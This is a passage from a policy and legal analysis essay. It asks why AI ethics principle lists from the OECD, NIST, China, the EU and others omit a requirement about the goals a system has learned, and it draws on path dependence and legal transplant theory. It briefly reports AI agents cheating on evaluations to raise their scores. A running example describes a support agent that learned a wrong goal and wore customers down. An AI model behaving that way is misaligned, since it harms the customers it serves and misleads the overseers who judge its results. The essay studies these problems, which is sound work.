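### The OECD and its privacy guidelines

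On 22 May 2019, about six weeks after the EU guidelines came out, the OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its five principles cover inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. An OECD committee developed the text from the work of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.

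The OECD had written principles for a new technology before, in its 1980 privacy guidelines. The preamble to the original 2019 text of its AI recommendation cites those guidelines, but this is weak evidence that they influenced the AI principles, since the preamble also cites OECD texts on cryptography and multinational enterprises. When the OECD publicised the AI principles, it presented the 1980 guidelines as a non-binding text that had gone on to shape privacy laws in many countries. The guidelines were therefore a precedent for the kind of instrument the OECD wanted, whether or not anyone copied their contents.

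The OECD's AI list shares some content with its 1980 privacy guidelines. Accountability has much the same role in both. The guidelines also let people challenge data about themselves, and the AI list asks for information that lets people challenge an AI system's output if it harms them.

Privacy has no principle of its own in the OECD's AI list, but appears among several values, including equality, dignity and labour rights. The OECD explains that the recommendation complements its existing standards on privacy and digital security and concentrates on issues specific to AI. Older rules can thus make an entry on a new list shorter, because the drafters can rely on them.

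The OECD's principle on robustness and safety is closer to product safety law than anything in the expert group's list. It requires systems to function appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse", wording that closely resembles the test for a safe product in EU law. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that "exhibit[s] undesired behaviour". The broadband company could meet this by switching the ticket agent off once it noticed the stock answers, without first finding out what the agent was pursuing. The OECD's definition of AI mentions a system's objectives, but none of its five principles sets a standard for them.

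### NIST and the vocabulary of engineers

The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR, and its best-known list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. Congress directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023, after a request for information, three workshops and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

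NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST took its definitions of validation, reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from technical standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and adapted its account of resilience from one of them. *AI Risk Management*, a published discussion with NIST's Elham Tabassi, stresses that organisations cannot improve what they cannot measure, which may explain why such definitions appealed.

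Both the standards and product law assess a system against its intended use. Validation, in the definition NIST uses from ISO's quality management vocabulary, is objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". An engineer validating the ticket agent would therefore compare its results with the use its supplier intended, much as a product lawyer would. Because the engineering model also leads to lists without a goal requirement, the absence of one is not by itself evidence of law's influence.

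The framework also drew on other lists. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a discussion draft, started from the OECD principles, the EU's seven requirements and a US executive order on AI in federal agencies. It matched NIST's own proposals to all three. According to *AI Risk Management*, the finished framework builds on the OECD recommendation.

The executive order said that federal AI should be "purposeful and performance-driven". As the NIST draft quotes it, this meant using AI where the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, so the purpose in question was the agency's. NIST grouped this requirement with accuracy and reliability. The framework similarly applies alignment to people's decisions, saying that responsible practices can help align their decisions about a system's design and use "with intended aim and values".

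NIST's 2021 draft came closer to checking a system's goals when it compared reliability to construct validity, a social science concept that includes "whether the data reflects what the user intends to measure and not other things". The US health program that predicted the cost of care would have failed this test, because its users wanted to measure the need for care. In the 2023 list, NIST replaced this account of reliability with ISO's, the ability "to perform as required, without failure". Construct validation remained only as an item in the framework's procedures for documenting tests. Even the 2021 version would have missed cases where a system learns the wrong goal from a good measure, because it examined only what people chose to measure.

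Human oversight is not one of NIST's seven characteristics. NIST mentions human intervention under safety, for systems that depart from their intended functions. The agency knew about the European requirement, since its 2021 draft had classed human agency and oversight as a guiding principle. One would expect this omission if the European requirement came partly from Article 22 of the GDPR, which has no general counterpart in US federal law. But NIST might have left oversight out anyway, because it prefers measurable properties and oversight depends on the people around a system as much as on the system itself.

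NIST has not replaced the 2023 list. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In slides dated 27 March, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work, and in August it described the revision on its website as in progress.

The changes the Action Plan ordered do not concern goals, although the agency has studied something close to them. According to the March slides, NIST had published research on how AI agents try to cheat on standardised evaluations to get higher scores.

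### China's eight principles

On 17 June 2019 a committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued a list of principles for "responsible" AI. China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence. Its chair was Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University. Technology Times lists eight principles: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, respect for privacy, security and controllability, inclusiveness and sharing, open cooperation, shared responsibility, and agile governance.

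Several of these match headings in the European lists, but the legal background was different. China did not adopt a comprehensive law on personal information until 2021, though its Cybersecurity Law of 2017 included some rules on personal data. The committee knew about the lists from abroad, and the G20, to which China belongs, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's in the same month. A privacy principle could have come from any of these sources.

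"Security and controllability" has no exact European equivalent. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) translates the first word as "safe/secure" because one Chinese word means both. Controllability concerns people's power over a system, so a fully controllable agent can still pursue something its owners never wanted, as long as they have no reason to step in.

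The committee asked, under harmony and friendliness, that AI development conform to human values and ethics. This request was the closest the committee came to a goal requirement, and it was directed at AI developers. Under agile governance, the committee called for research into the risks of more advanced AI.

### Asilomar and value alignment

The Asilomar AI Principles are older than all these official lists, and they do contain a goal requirement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, developed them with attendees of its January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. The organisers collected proposals from earlier reports on AI, revised them with the participants and kept only those that at least 90% of attendees supported. The attendees included many AI researchers and some of the best-known writers on the long-term risks of AI.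 Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering, an earlier example of scientific self-regulation.

Under the tenth of the 23 principles, "Value Alignment", developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Each part goes further than the official lists. The principle covers goals as well as behaviour, so a month of good results would not satisfy it. "Assured" implies that someone has to produce evidence, and "throughout their operation" includes goals that change after the system is sold.

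The principle is still far from a rule that a regulator could apply, because it contains no test or standard of proof and doesn't say how autonomous a system has to be to be covered. "Human values" are also different from the intentions of the people responsible for a system. An agent that wore customers down because the broadband company wanted it to would match the company's intentions but presumably not human values.

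The Asilomar list has privacy principles too, including one on people's right to access and control the data they generate. It also covers a subject that the European lawyers did not include, but it has no principle on discrimination or bias, which every European list includes as an essential requirement.

Lack of access cannot explain why the expert group left out value alignment, because the idea was in the Asilomar principles. The Commission had asked the group to build on existing guidance and go beyond it, and Smuha names the Asilomar principles among the earlier efforts. They were also one of the six documents behind AI4People, the project that supplied the draft's ethical principles.

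### Two other lists without a legal starting point

Two other prominent lists by scientists and engineers do not include goals, or at least not in their main principles. This suggests that the absence of a legal model is not enough to bring goals onto a list.

*Ethically Aligned Design* comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards. Floridi and colleagues describe its second version, published in December 2017, as a crowd-sourced treatise with contributions from 250 people. Its general principles were human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. The first is partly modelled on law, since it refers to human rights law. Two other chapters dealt with goals. One covered how to build a community's norms into autonomous systems, and the other covered the safety of artificial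 general intelligence, including the danger that more capable systems will behave in unintended ways.

The IEEE's 2019 edition expanded its general principles to eight. The additions included "data agency", which is people's control over their own data, and "effectiveness", which calls for evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. These additions brought the list closer to data protection and product law, although the IEEE was not writing a law.

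The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, issued the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with leading universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry group. The 15 principles cover research, use and governance. The last one, on long-term planning, encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The drafters evidently took very capable AI seriously, but they did not require anyone to show what goals a system was pursuing.

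### What the surveys counted, and what they could miss

Two surveys cover far more documents. For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents from public bodies, companies and other organisations. They labelled passages by subject, by hand, and grouped the labels into 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six were beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

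*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorts the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, and professional responsibility in 78%. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values were the least common, at 69% each. The more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes.

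Neither survey has a category for a system's goals. This could mean that hardly any document mentioned them, or that the coders put them under another category.

NIST's *Crosswalk*, which compares lists, illustrates how the second can happen. It uses the seven characteristics as rows and fills in matching terms from other texts, including the proposed EU AI Act. The proposal had a whole article requiring human oversight, but this requirement does not appear in the table because there is no row for it.

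The surveys did not start from a fixed list in this way, but they also had to merge similar ideas. Jobin and her co-authors mention aligning AI with human values under beneficence, as one of several ways to promote good. A requirement about a system's goals could therefore be counted under beneficence and not appear separately in the results. In the Harvard survey, which included the Asilomar principles, value alignment would fit best under the promotion of human values or human control. That survey's fairness theme must also be broad, since it covers all 36 documents and the Asilomar list has no principle on bias.

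The same thing happened in the work that led to the expert group's list. Floridi and colleagues condensed 47 principles from six documents into five and found "an impressive and reassuring degree of coherence and overlap". One of the 47 was value alignment, which concerns the goals systems pursue, but none of the five is about goals. They included "capability caution", another Asilomar idea, in the heading on non-maleficence, next to privacy and security. Anyone who read only the synthesis would not have known that one of the six documents had a requirement about systems' goals.

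The surveys still suggest that goal requirements were rare. Jobin and her co-authors built their categories from the texts, and they included solidarity even though it appeared in only six documents. If dozens of lists had required evidence about a system's goals, the coders would probably have noticed. Counting the lists that did would require coding the documents again with that question in mind.

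### The lists side by side

| Document | Drafters | Main models | Goal requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | AI researchers and others at a conference | Earlier reports on AI; scientific self-regulation | Yes, for highly autonomous systems |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017, 2019) | Professional association of engineers | Engineering practice, ethics, human rights | Not in the general principles; related chapters |
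| EU Ethics Guidelines (2019) | Expert group appointed by the Commission | Fundamental rights, medical ethics, parts of EU legislation | No |
| OECD principles (2019) | Mixed expert group, then an OECD committee | Human rights, existing OECD standards | No |
| Beijing AI Principles (2019) | Research institutes, universities, companies | Research ethics, long-term planning | No; research on future risks |
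| China's governance principles (2019) | Committee under a ministry | National policy, lists from abroad | No; development should conform to human values |
| NIST framework (2023) | Measurement agency, with public comment | Technical standards, earlier lists | No |

Only one of the seven lists has a requirement about goals, and its drafters did not start from law. This fits the idea that legal categories kept goals off the other lists. But the Beijing and NIST lists draw little on legal categories and also lack such a requirement, so any explanation based on path dependence has to allow that something other than law can lead to the same omission.

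Seven cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. NIST started from the OECD and EU lists, while the EU's expert group took its principles from a project that had compared Asilomar, the IEEE and others. The OECD and the expert group worked during the same months. If one influential list left goals out, later drafters may have left them out because they used it as a template, in which case the repeated gaps in the table would have a single cause.

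The drafters also differed in what they believed about AI. Many people went to Asilomar because they already worried about systems with goals of their own. They would probably have written a principle on value alignment even if they had started from the GDPR. Ministries and standards agencies had to produce lists that companies could use at once on the systems they were selling.

The expert group offers a partial check, because its members shared a legal model but disagreed about the future. They all started from fundamental rights, yet they were divided over whether the guidelines should cover artificial general intelligence. Smuha calls this the "most blatant" subject of conflicting comments in the public consultation, where opinion was divided in the same way.

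## What do path dependence and legal transplant theory predict?

The expert group started from existing law and produced a list with no goal requirement, but the starting point may not explain the omission. If it does, other things should also be true, and two theories help identify them. Path dependence theory, which comes mainly from economics, is about early choices that become hard to reverse. Legal transplant theory, from comparative law, is about what happens to a rule when lawmakers copy it from elsewhere.

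### A stricter claim than "history matters"

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) distinguishes a broad sense of path dependence from a narrow one. In the broad sense, earlier events affect what can happen later. For example, a group that has organised 40% of its potential members is in a different position if that share has fallen from 100% than if it has risen from 10%. Almost everything is path dependent in this sense, and this does not imply that anyone is unable to change course.

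Pierson uses "path dependence" in the narrow sense, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely because the cost of switching to an alternative rises. Economists call this increasing returns. Pierson quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi, who says path dependence has to mean that "the costs of reversal are very high".

The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard of the 1870s, which the economist Paul David argued in 1985 had survived because of when people adopted it rather than because it was efficient. As Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) recount in *Path Dependence*, the rival Dvorak layout of the 1930s supposedly failed because nobody learned to type on machines that were so hard to find, and without trained typists the machines stayed scarce.

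Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, defines path dependence more strictly. The process must be highly sensitive to early events and tend to continue in the same direction, and the early events must be contingent, meaning that earlier conditions cannot explain them. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), a blog post about Mahoney's article, gives the example of the US interstate highways. The programme favoured cars over trains in the 1950s, and it is now difficult to make passenger rail profitable.

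The expert group's list would probably fail Mahoney's test for path dependence, which requires a starting event that earlier conditions can't explain. The move to computer files explains Europe's first data protection laws quite well, and the group had good reasons to start from fundamental rights. The group also wrote the list in less than ten months, which left little time for its early choices to become hard to reverse.

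The narrow sense of path dependence fits the years after 2019 better. The Commission based its White Paper on the seven requirements, legislators based much of the AI Act on the White Paper, and standards bodies are now working from the Act. Each step gave more people a reason to keep the same headings. So older law could have shaped the list without locking anyone in, and the list could have become hard to change later, whatever its origins.

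### One red ball and one black ball

Pierson explains increasing returns with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. The table shows what happens if the early draws are all red.

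| Draws so far, all red | Balls in the urn | Chance that the next ball is red | Chance that red has the majority in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 red, 1 black | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 red, 1 black | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 3 red, 1 black | 75% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 5 red, 1 black | 83% | about 97% |

A single draw matters much less later on. If the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, another red draw raises the share of red from 50% to only 50.05%, so the share eventually settles down. After two draws, the urn contains one, two or three red balls with equal probability, and in the long run every share of red between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Two urns that start out identical can end up 90% red and 20% red, and the difference comes mostly from the first few draws.

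Pierson takes four properties of such processes from the economist Brian Arthur. The result is unpredictable, it becomes harder to change over time, early accidents do not cancel out, and people may end up with something worse than an alternative they passed over. The urn illustrates only the first three, since neither colour is better.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objects to using the urn as the model case because only the number of balls of each colour matters, not the order in which they were drawn. Drawing red, red, black leaves three red balls and two black, as does drawing black, red, red. Page calls this "phat" dependence, rearranging the letters of "path". Historians usually care about order, and it could matter for AI too. If developers had had an accepted test for learned goals in 2018, the expert group could have cited it, whereas the same test in 2026 would come after legislators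 had written the AI Act around intended purpose.

Page also points out that history can affect what happens at a given time without affecting the eventual result. The gold strike near Sutter's Mill may have changed which part of the American West filled up first, but people would have moved from Ohio to California anyway. Legal categories may similarly have delayed a goal requirement rather than prevented it. The 2019 lists don't show which happened, because they would look the same in both cases.

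### Persistence need not mean error

Path dependence is often used to argue that people are stuck with a bad choice. In Arthur's 1989 example, which Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce, two technologies compete. The first adopter of technology A gets a payoff of 10, while the first adopter of B gets 4. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten earlier adopters and B's by 3. With 30 earlier adopters, either technology gives 13, but with 100, A gives 20 and B gives 34. If people consider only what they would get today, they all choose A, so B never gains the adopters it needs to give the higher payoff.

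Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people often look further ahead. Adopters who expect many others to follow can choose B from the start, and a company that owns B can cut its price for the first customers. They also dispute the keyboard story. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised a US Navy study that found the Dvorak layout superior, and several other studies found little or no advantage.

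They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which differ in whether persistence does any harm and whether anyone could have avoided it. Applied to the missing goal requirement, they would mean the following:

- First degree: the omission persists but costs nothing, because the requirements on safety, fairness and oversight already catch every bad goal that matters.
- Second degree: the omission looks like a mistake today, but the group could not have known that in 2019.
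- Third degree: the group could have included a workable goal requirement at a reasonable cost, and failed to do so.

Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. The Asilomar principle on value alignment had made the idea public by 2017, but it included no test that a regulator could apply, so it is only weak evidence of third-degree path dependence.

Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident that law corrects its own mistakes, because nobody can own a better rule and profit from selling it. But they cite research by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on US state laws for limited liability companies. Lawmakers valued agreement and the states' laws tended to become uniform, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one.

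### How a legal category could become hard to leave

Learning is one source of path dependence. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) examines why company lawyers keep using standard terms. Once lawyers and courts know how a clause works, reusing it is cheaper than drafting a new one. Similarly, in 2018 the expert group could borrow ideas such as privacy by design that many companies already understood. A requirement about goals would have needed new definitions, new tests and people trained to apply them.

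Kahan and Klausner also discuss network effects, which give people a reason to coordinate because a term becomes more valuable as more people use it. A company that sells in several countries can manage its obligations more easily if those countries' lists have the same headings, and a government that adds an unfamiliar heading makes the lists harder to compare. Kahan and Klausner add that behavioural biases can also lead to standard terms, in which case the familiar term may have no real advantage.

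Institutions are another source of persistence. Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to increasing returns, partly because its formal institutions resist change and partly because people in power can use it to gain more power. A product safety authority already has staff, procedures and a budget for inspecting products. It can easily enforce requirements that fit those procedures, but examining an AI system's learned goals would require different skills.

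Precedent can have the same effect in courts. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* applies three versions of the theory to common law systems, where courts generally follow earlier decisions. In the increasing returns version, each decision makes a similar one more likely. In the evolutionary version, law changes in bursts, but its history still constrains it. In the sequencing version, the order in which people consider options affects which one they choose.

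A small example shows how sequencing works. Three legislators have to choose between a rule on goals, a rule on human oversight and no new rule. Each votes for whichever option they rank higher.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goals | Oversight | No rule |
| B | Oversight | No rule | Goals |
| C | No rule | Goals | Oversight |

Goals beat oversight by two votes to one, oversight beats no rule, and no rule beats goals. If the legislators vote first on goals against oversight, goals win but then lose to no rule. If they vote first on oversight against no rule, oversight wins but then loses to goals. The order of the votes therefore determines whether the same people, with the same preferences, adopt a goal requirement or nothing. This matters more for a parliament that votes on amendments than for the expert group, which worked by consensus.

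Precedent can also keep people from noticing that something is new. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, judges have less need to justify a decision when they see no novelty in the case, which arguably makes them less likely to detect changed conditions. The expert group was not a court bound by precedent, but a drafter who files the ticket agent's behaviour under "safety" has a similar reason not to look further, because the list already seems to cover the problem.

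The US Federal Trade Commission, which develops privacy rules case by case, has ordered companies to delete algorithms built with wrongfully obtained data. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* argues that even such a path-breaking remedy can rest on the same theory of harm as earlier ones. Orders to erase a model under the GDPR likewise depend on how the company used people's data.

The more that relies on a category, the harder it is to replace. Bell's *Path Dependence and Legal Development* calls this embeddedness, and adds that path dependence can affect whether the law deals with a problem at all. Intended purpose is deeply embedded in the AI Act. Legislators used it to classify systems, define performance, set the standard for tests and decide when a change requires a new assessment. Replacing it with learned goals would mean rewriting all these provisions, whereas adding a separate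 requirement about goals would change much less.

Finally, constraints can limit the options even without increasing returns. Page gives the example of wage controls in the US during the Second World War, which stopped employers from raising pay but not from offering health benefits. Employers therefore used benefits to compete for workers, and much of American health care developed around employers. EU legislators are constrained too. As Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. It has wide powers over the internal market, which makes product rules an attractive form for many kinds of law. This helps explain the AI Act, but it explains much less about the expert group's list, which was voluntary and needed no such power.

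### Rules that move from one place to another

In *Legal Transplants* (1974), the legal historian Alan Watson argued that borrowing is the most common way for law to change. His main example was the adoption of Roman law across much of Europe. Rules written for one society worked in others that had little in common with it, and the borrowers often knew little about the original setting. On this view, drafters take what is familiar and respected, even if something else would fit better.

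Pierre Legrand replied in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997) that only the words of a rule can move to another country. He argued that a rule's meaning comes from the training, history and assumptions of the people who interpret it, so lawyers elsewhere make a different rule out of the same words.

Gunther Teubner took a third position in *Legal Irritants* (1998). An EU directive had introduced the continental idea of good faith into British consumer contract law, where judges had no such general doctrine. Teubner expected the idea to act as an irritant, setting off changes in the surrounding law that would also change the idea itself. It would neither work as it did in Germany nor remain separate and without effect.

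All three were writing about countries. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) gives a recent example, in which other jurisdictions, including some US states, have copied the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. Watson would count this as a success, but Legrand would ask whether an American judge, who has no European right to data protection to draw on, understands the rule in the same way.

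The expert group and the AI Act's drafters instead moved categories between fields of law within the EU. The courts and the legal culture stay largely the same, which makes the move easier than Legrand's argument would suggest. But specialists in different fields can still read the same word differently. *AI Safety* (2024) observes that the 2021 draft of the AI Act often mentioned safety, mostly in reference to protecting people's health or to the "safety components" of products. The research field called AI safety also studies systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

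The word "purpose" creates a similar risk, because borrowed vocabulary can keep drafters from noticing a gap as well as cause one. If someone in a drafting meeting asks whether the text covers the purpose of an AI system, a data protection lawyer and a product lawyer can both answer yes, one thinking of the controller's purpose and the other of the intended purpose. Everyone may then wrongly believe that the text covers what the system itself is pursuing.

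If Watson is right, drafters who copy a category also copy its limits, so a list built from laws without a category for learned goals will not have one either. If Legrand is right, the copied words may come to mean something else, for better or worse. If Teubner is right, the gap might close as courts apply the requirements. For example, if a requirement stated that a system must behave "as intended", judges deciding whether the ticket agent complied might begin to examine what it had learned to pursue, although nobody wrote the requirement for that.

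### Product safety, fundamental rights and baggage

Researchers have applied these ideas mostly to the AI Act. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on product rules, which many later laws had also used. The main enforcement bodies were also familiar from product law. This pattern fits both learning and sunk institutions, since officials could reuse text and authorities they already had.

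Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, use institutional path dependence more directly. They argue that the Act's combination of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it does not account for the structural differences between the two traditions. Path dependence is one of three themes they use to explain the difficulties, along with the pacing problem (law's difficulty in keeping up with technology) and the regulatory lens. In an earlier version of the paper, first available in 2022, they called the draft Act a "medley" of two legal repertoires. Their argument concerns the design of binding legislation, so it supports the idea that inherited institutions matter after 2021 but provides little evidence about the voluntary list of 2019.

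The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating the harms of AI as risks is a choice, and that risk regulation brings "baggage" from the fields where it developed. Its tools are useful, but it deals badly with harms that are hard to quantify and gives the public few ways to take part.

The ticket agent shows how this baggage could affect a goal requirement. Risk assessors commonly combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. An assessor who relied on records from a month of easy tickets would estimate the likelihood at close to zero and class the agent as low-risk, even though it already had the wrong goal.

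Kaminski and Selbst look at another consequence, which comes from treating AI systems as products rather than bureaucratic processes. Suppose a welfare office uses software to decide who gets a benefit. Someone who sees the software as a product will ask whether it passed its tests before sale, while someone who sees it as part of a bureaucratic process will ask whether applicants can be heard and appeal. Neither would necessarily ask what objective the software had learned, so treating AI as a product cannot fully explain why that question is left out.

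They also call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", in which hard law surrounds a softer interior of technical standards. The Act therefore depends heavily on private standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) likewise notes that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are much less mature than those for health and safety, and that it is uncertain how well product rules, which have to apply consistently across the EU, can protect different rights. Teubner would expect such friction when lawmakers bring one body of law into another.

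Some borrowing may reflect the EU legislator's confidence more than any constraint on it. Papakonstantinou and De Hert, who proposed the idea of GDPR mimesis, see the imitation as one sign that the legislator has become surer of its right to make technology policy. A legislator that copies a model because it likes the results could stop at any time, so this copying would be path dependence only in the broad sense.

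### Four predictions

If inherited legal categories shaped the lists, the requirements should be detailed where the law was detailed, and vague or absent where the law did not cover the subject. The best evidence would be a list that repeats details found only in a statute, such as the conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Prominent requirements with no legal source would count against the prediction. Even if the prediction holds, it shows only that drafters used the law for the subjects they included, not that the law caused them to leave others out.

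Lists without a legal model should mention AI systems' goals more often, since their drafters had less reason to stay within legal categories. A fair test would compare committees that met at about the same time and had similar beliefs about AI but started from different texts. Real committees rarely differ only in their starting texts. Many of the Asilomar attendees were already worried about systems' goals, and engineers have inherited categories of their own.

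The theories also predict how a drafting group would respond if a member proposed that developers show what their system is pursuing. Colleagues used to legal categories would probably ask which right the proposal protects, who would be responsible and what harm it would prevent. The group may then rewrite the proposal as a duty to keep systems robust or under human control, or drop it. The best evidence would be a series of drafts in which a passage about a system's goals gradually becomes one about people's duties. If members rejected the proposal because they thought AI systems had no goals, legal categories would not explain the rejection.

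Path dependence predicts that later additions will arrive through a new instrument and leave the old list intact. Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that choices made under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change. Once people have built guidance, standards and training around seven headings, it is easier to add a separate code or chapter than to reopen the headings. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which Kaminski and Selbst describe as a later departure from the product framework, were added in this way. The prediction would be weakened if a revised list included a new heading on goals, or if a court or standards body read a goal requirement into the existing words, as Teubner's theory allows. Legislators also often add new chapters because they are short of time, so the pattern is good evidence of path dependence only if changing the old text would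 have been disruptive.

The main rival explanations are that drafters doubted whether AI systems had goals worth regulating and that nobody knew how to test for such goals. The next table lists what each explanation predicts.

| If legal categories kept goals out | If drafters doubted that systems had such goals | If nobody knew how to test for goals |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements track legal sources | Possible, but not needed | Possible, but not needed |
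| Lists without a legal model mention goals more often | Lists by people who expect more capable AI mention goals more often | Lists of broad aims mention goals more often than lists meant for audits |
| Drafters recast goal proposals in legal terms or drop them | Drafters drop them as speculative | Drafters drop them as unmeasurable or call for research |
| Goals arrive later in a new instrument | Goals arrive once systems visibly pursue them, in a new text or an old one | Goals arrive once tests exist, in a new text or an old one |

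A finished list rarely shows which of these three explanations applies, because each would produce a list without a goal requirement. The reasons drafters gave while debating the text and the changes they made between versions are more informative.

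## Did inherited legal categories keep goals off the list?

Inherited legal categories alone do not easily explain why goals were left off the list. The expert group discussed AI systems whose goals might drift from human values, and members were still arguing about them at their last meeting, so legal categories cannot have hidden the subject. The recorded reasons for leaving it out concern the future of AI rather than the law.

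### Section 5.5 of the 2018 draft

The draft's chapter on ethical purpose ended with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, citizen scoring, lethal autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". The High-Level Expert Group on AI opened the section on longer-term concerns (5.5) by admitting that its members had not reached agreement, and asked the public for views.

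The group then wrote that all current AI worked only in particular domains and needed well-trained scientists and engineers "to precisely specify its targets". It named three future developments that might cause concern: artificial consciousness; artificial moral agents, which would make their own moral judgements and act on them; and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. It thought such scenarios might be very unlikely but could cause very great harm, and it recommended investing in work to reduce the uncertainty.

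Footnote 20 dealt with self-improving systems, where a system designs a more powerful successor, which then designs another. The group warned that even if developers carefully built human values into the first system, "goal-permanence and value alignment would not be assured". Goal permanence means that a system keeps the same goals as it changes. The group added that the problem did not yet apply to current systems.

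The footnote describes a gap between the goals people give a system and the goals it ends up with. A goal requirement would test for this gap. But the group placed the gap entirely in the future, although the ticket agent that learned to make customers say "thank you" has the same gap and never redesigned itself. Anyone who believed that engineers precisely specify a system's targets would have seen no need to look for such a gap, because the only goals to inspect would be the ones people had written down.

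Section 5.5 was also separate from the ten requirements, which came in the next chapter, so the list would have had no goal requirement even if the group had kept the whole section.

### What survived in April 2019

The final guidelines still discuss longer-term concerns, in a short paragraph and a footnote near the end of the document, after the assessment list.

| Subject | December 2018 | April 2019 |
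|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Limited to particular domains; people specify its targets | The same |
| Examples of long-term concerns | Three developments named in the main text | Moved to a footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic |
| Goal permanence and value alignment | Footnote 20 | Gone |
| Recommended response | Invest in reducing the uncertainty | Assess the subject regularly |

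The journalists Klöver and Fanta wrote in *No red lines* that only a footnote was left, overlooking the short paragraph. They were right about the substance, since a reader of the final text would not learn that the concern involved a system's goals. The best-preserved part is the sentence about people specifying targets.

### Two accounts of the dispute

Smuha writes that no subject caused as much discussion as artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents, which the group debated until the last hour of its last meeting. Most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important. They disagreed about whether these two developments counted as such risks, and often did not split by stakeholder group.

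Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, gives a more critical account. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and proposed lines on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and covert AI systems. Industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also blamed industry.

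However, the article names the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi as the main opponents of including the long-term concerns, and reports that both had threatened to withdraw if these stayed in the document. It quotes neither of them, so this is one side's account. The account fits Floridi's later view that talk of what AI wants is "silly at best".

Both accounts can be true if the red lines were lost mainly because of industry and section 5.5 mainly because of a dispute among experts. In neither account was the law a cause. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not adopt, quotes Metzinger's verdict from the day the guidelines came out (Haggstrom, 2019). Metzinger called their legal anchoring in European values "excellent" but wrote that the substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed". He had good reason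 to name the cause of that loss, so his praise for the legal basis suggests that he did not think the law was responsible.

### Testing the predictions

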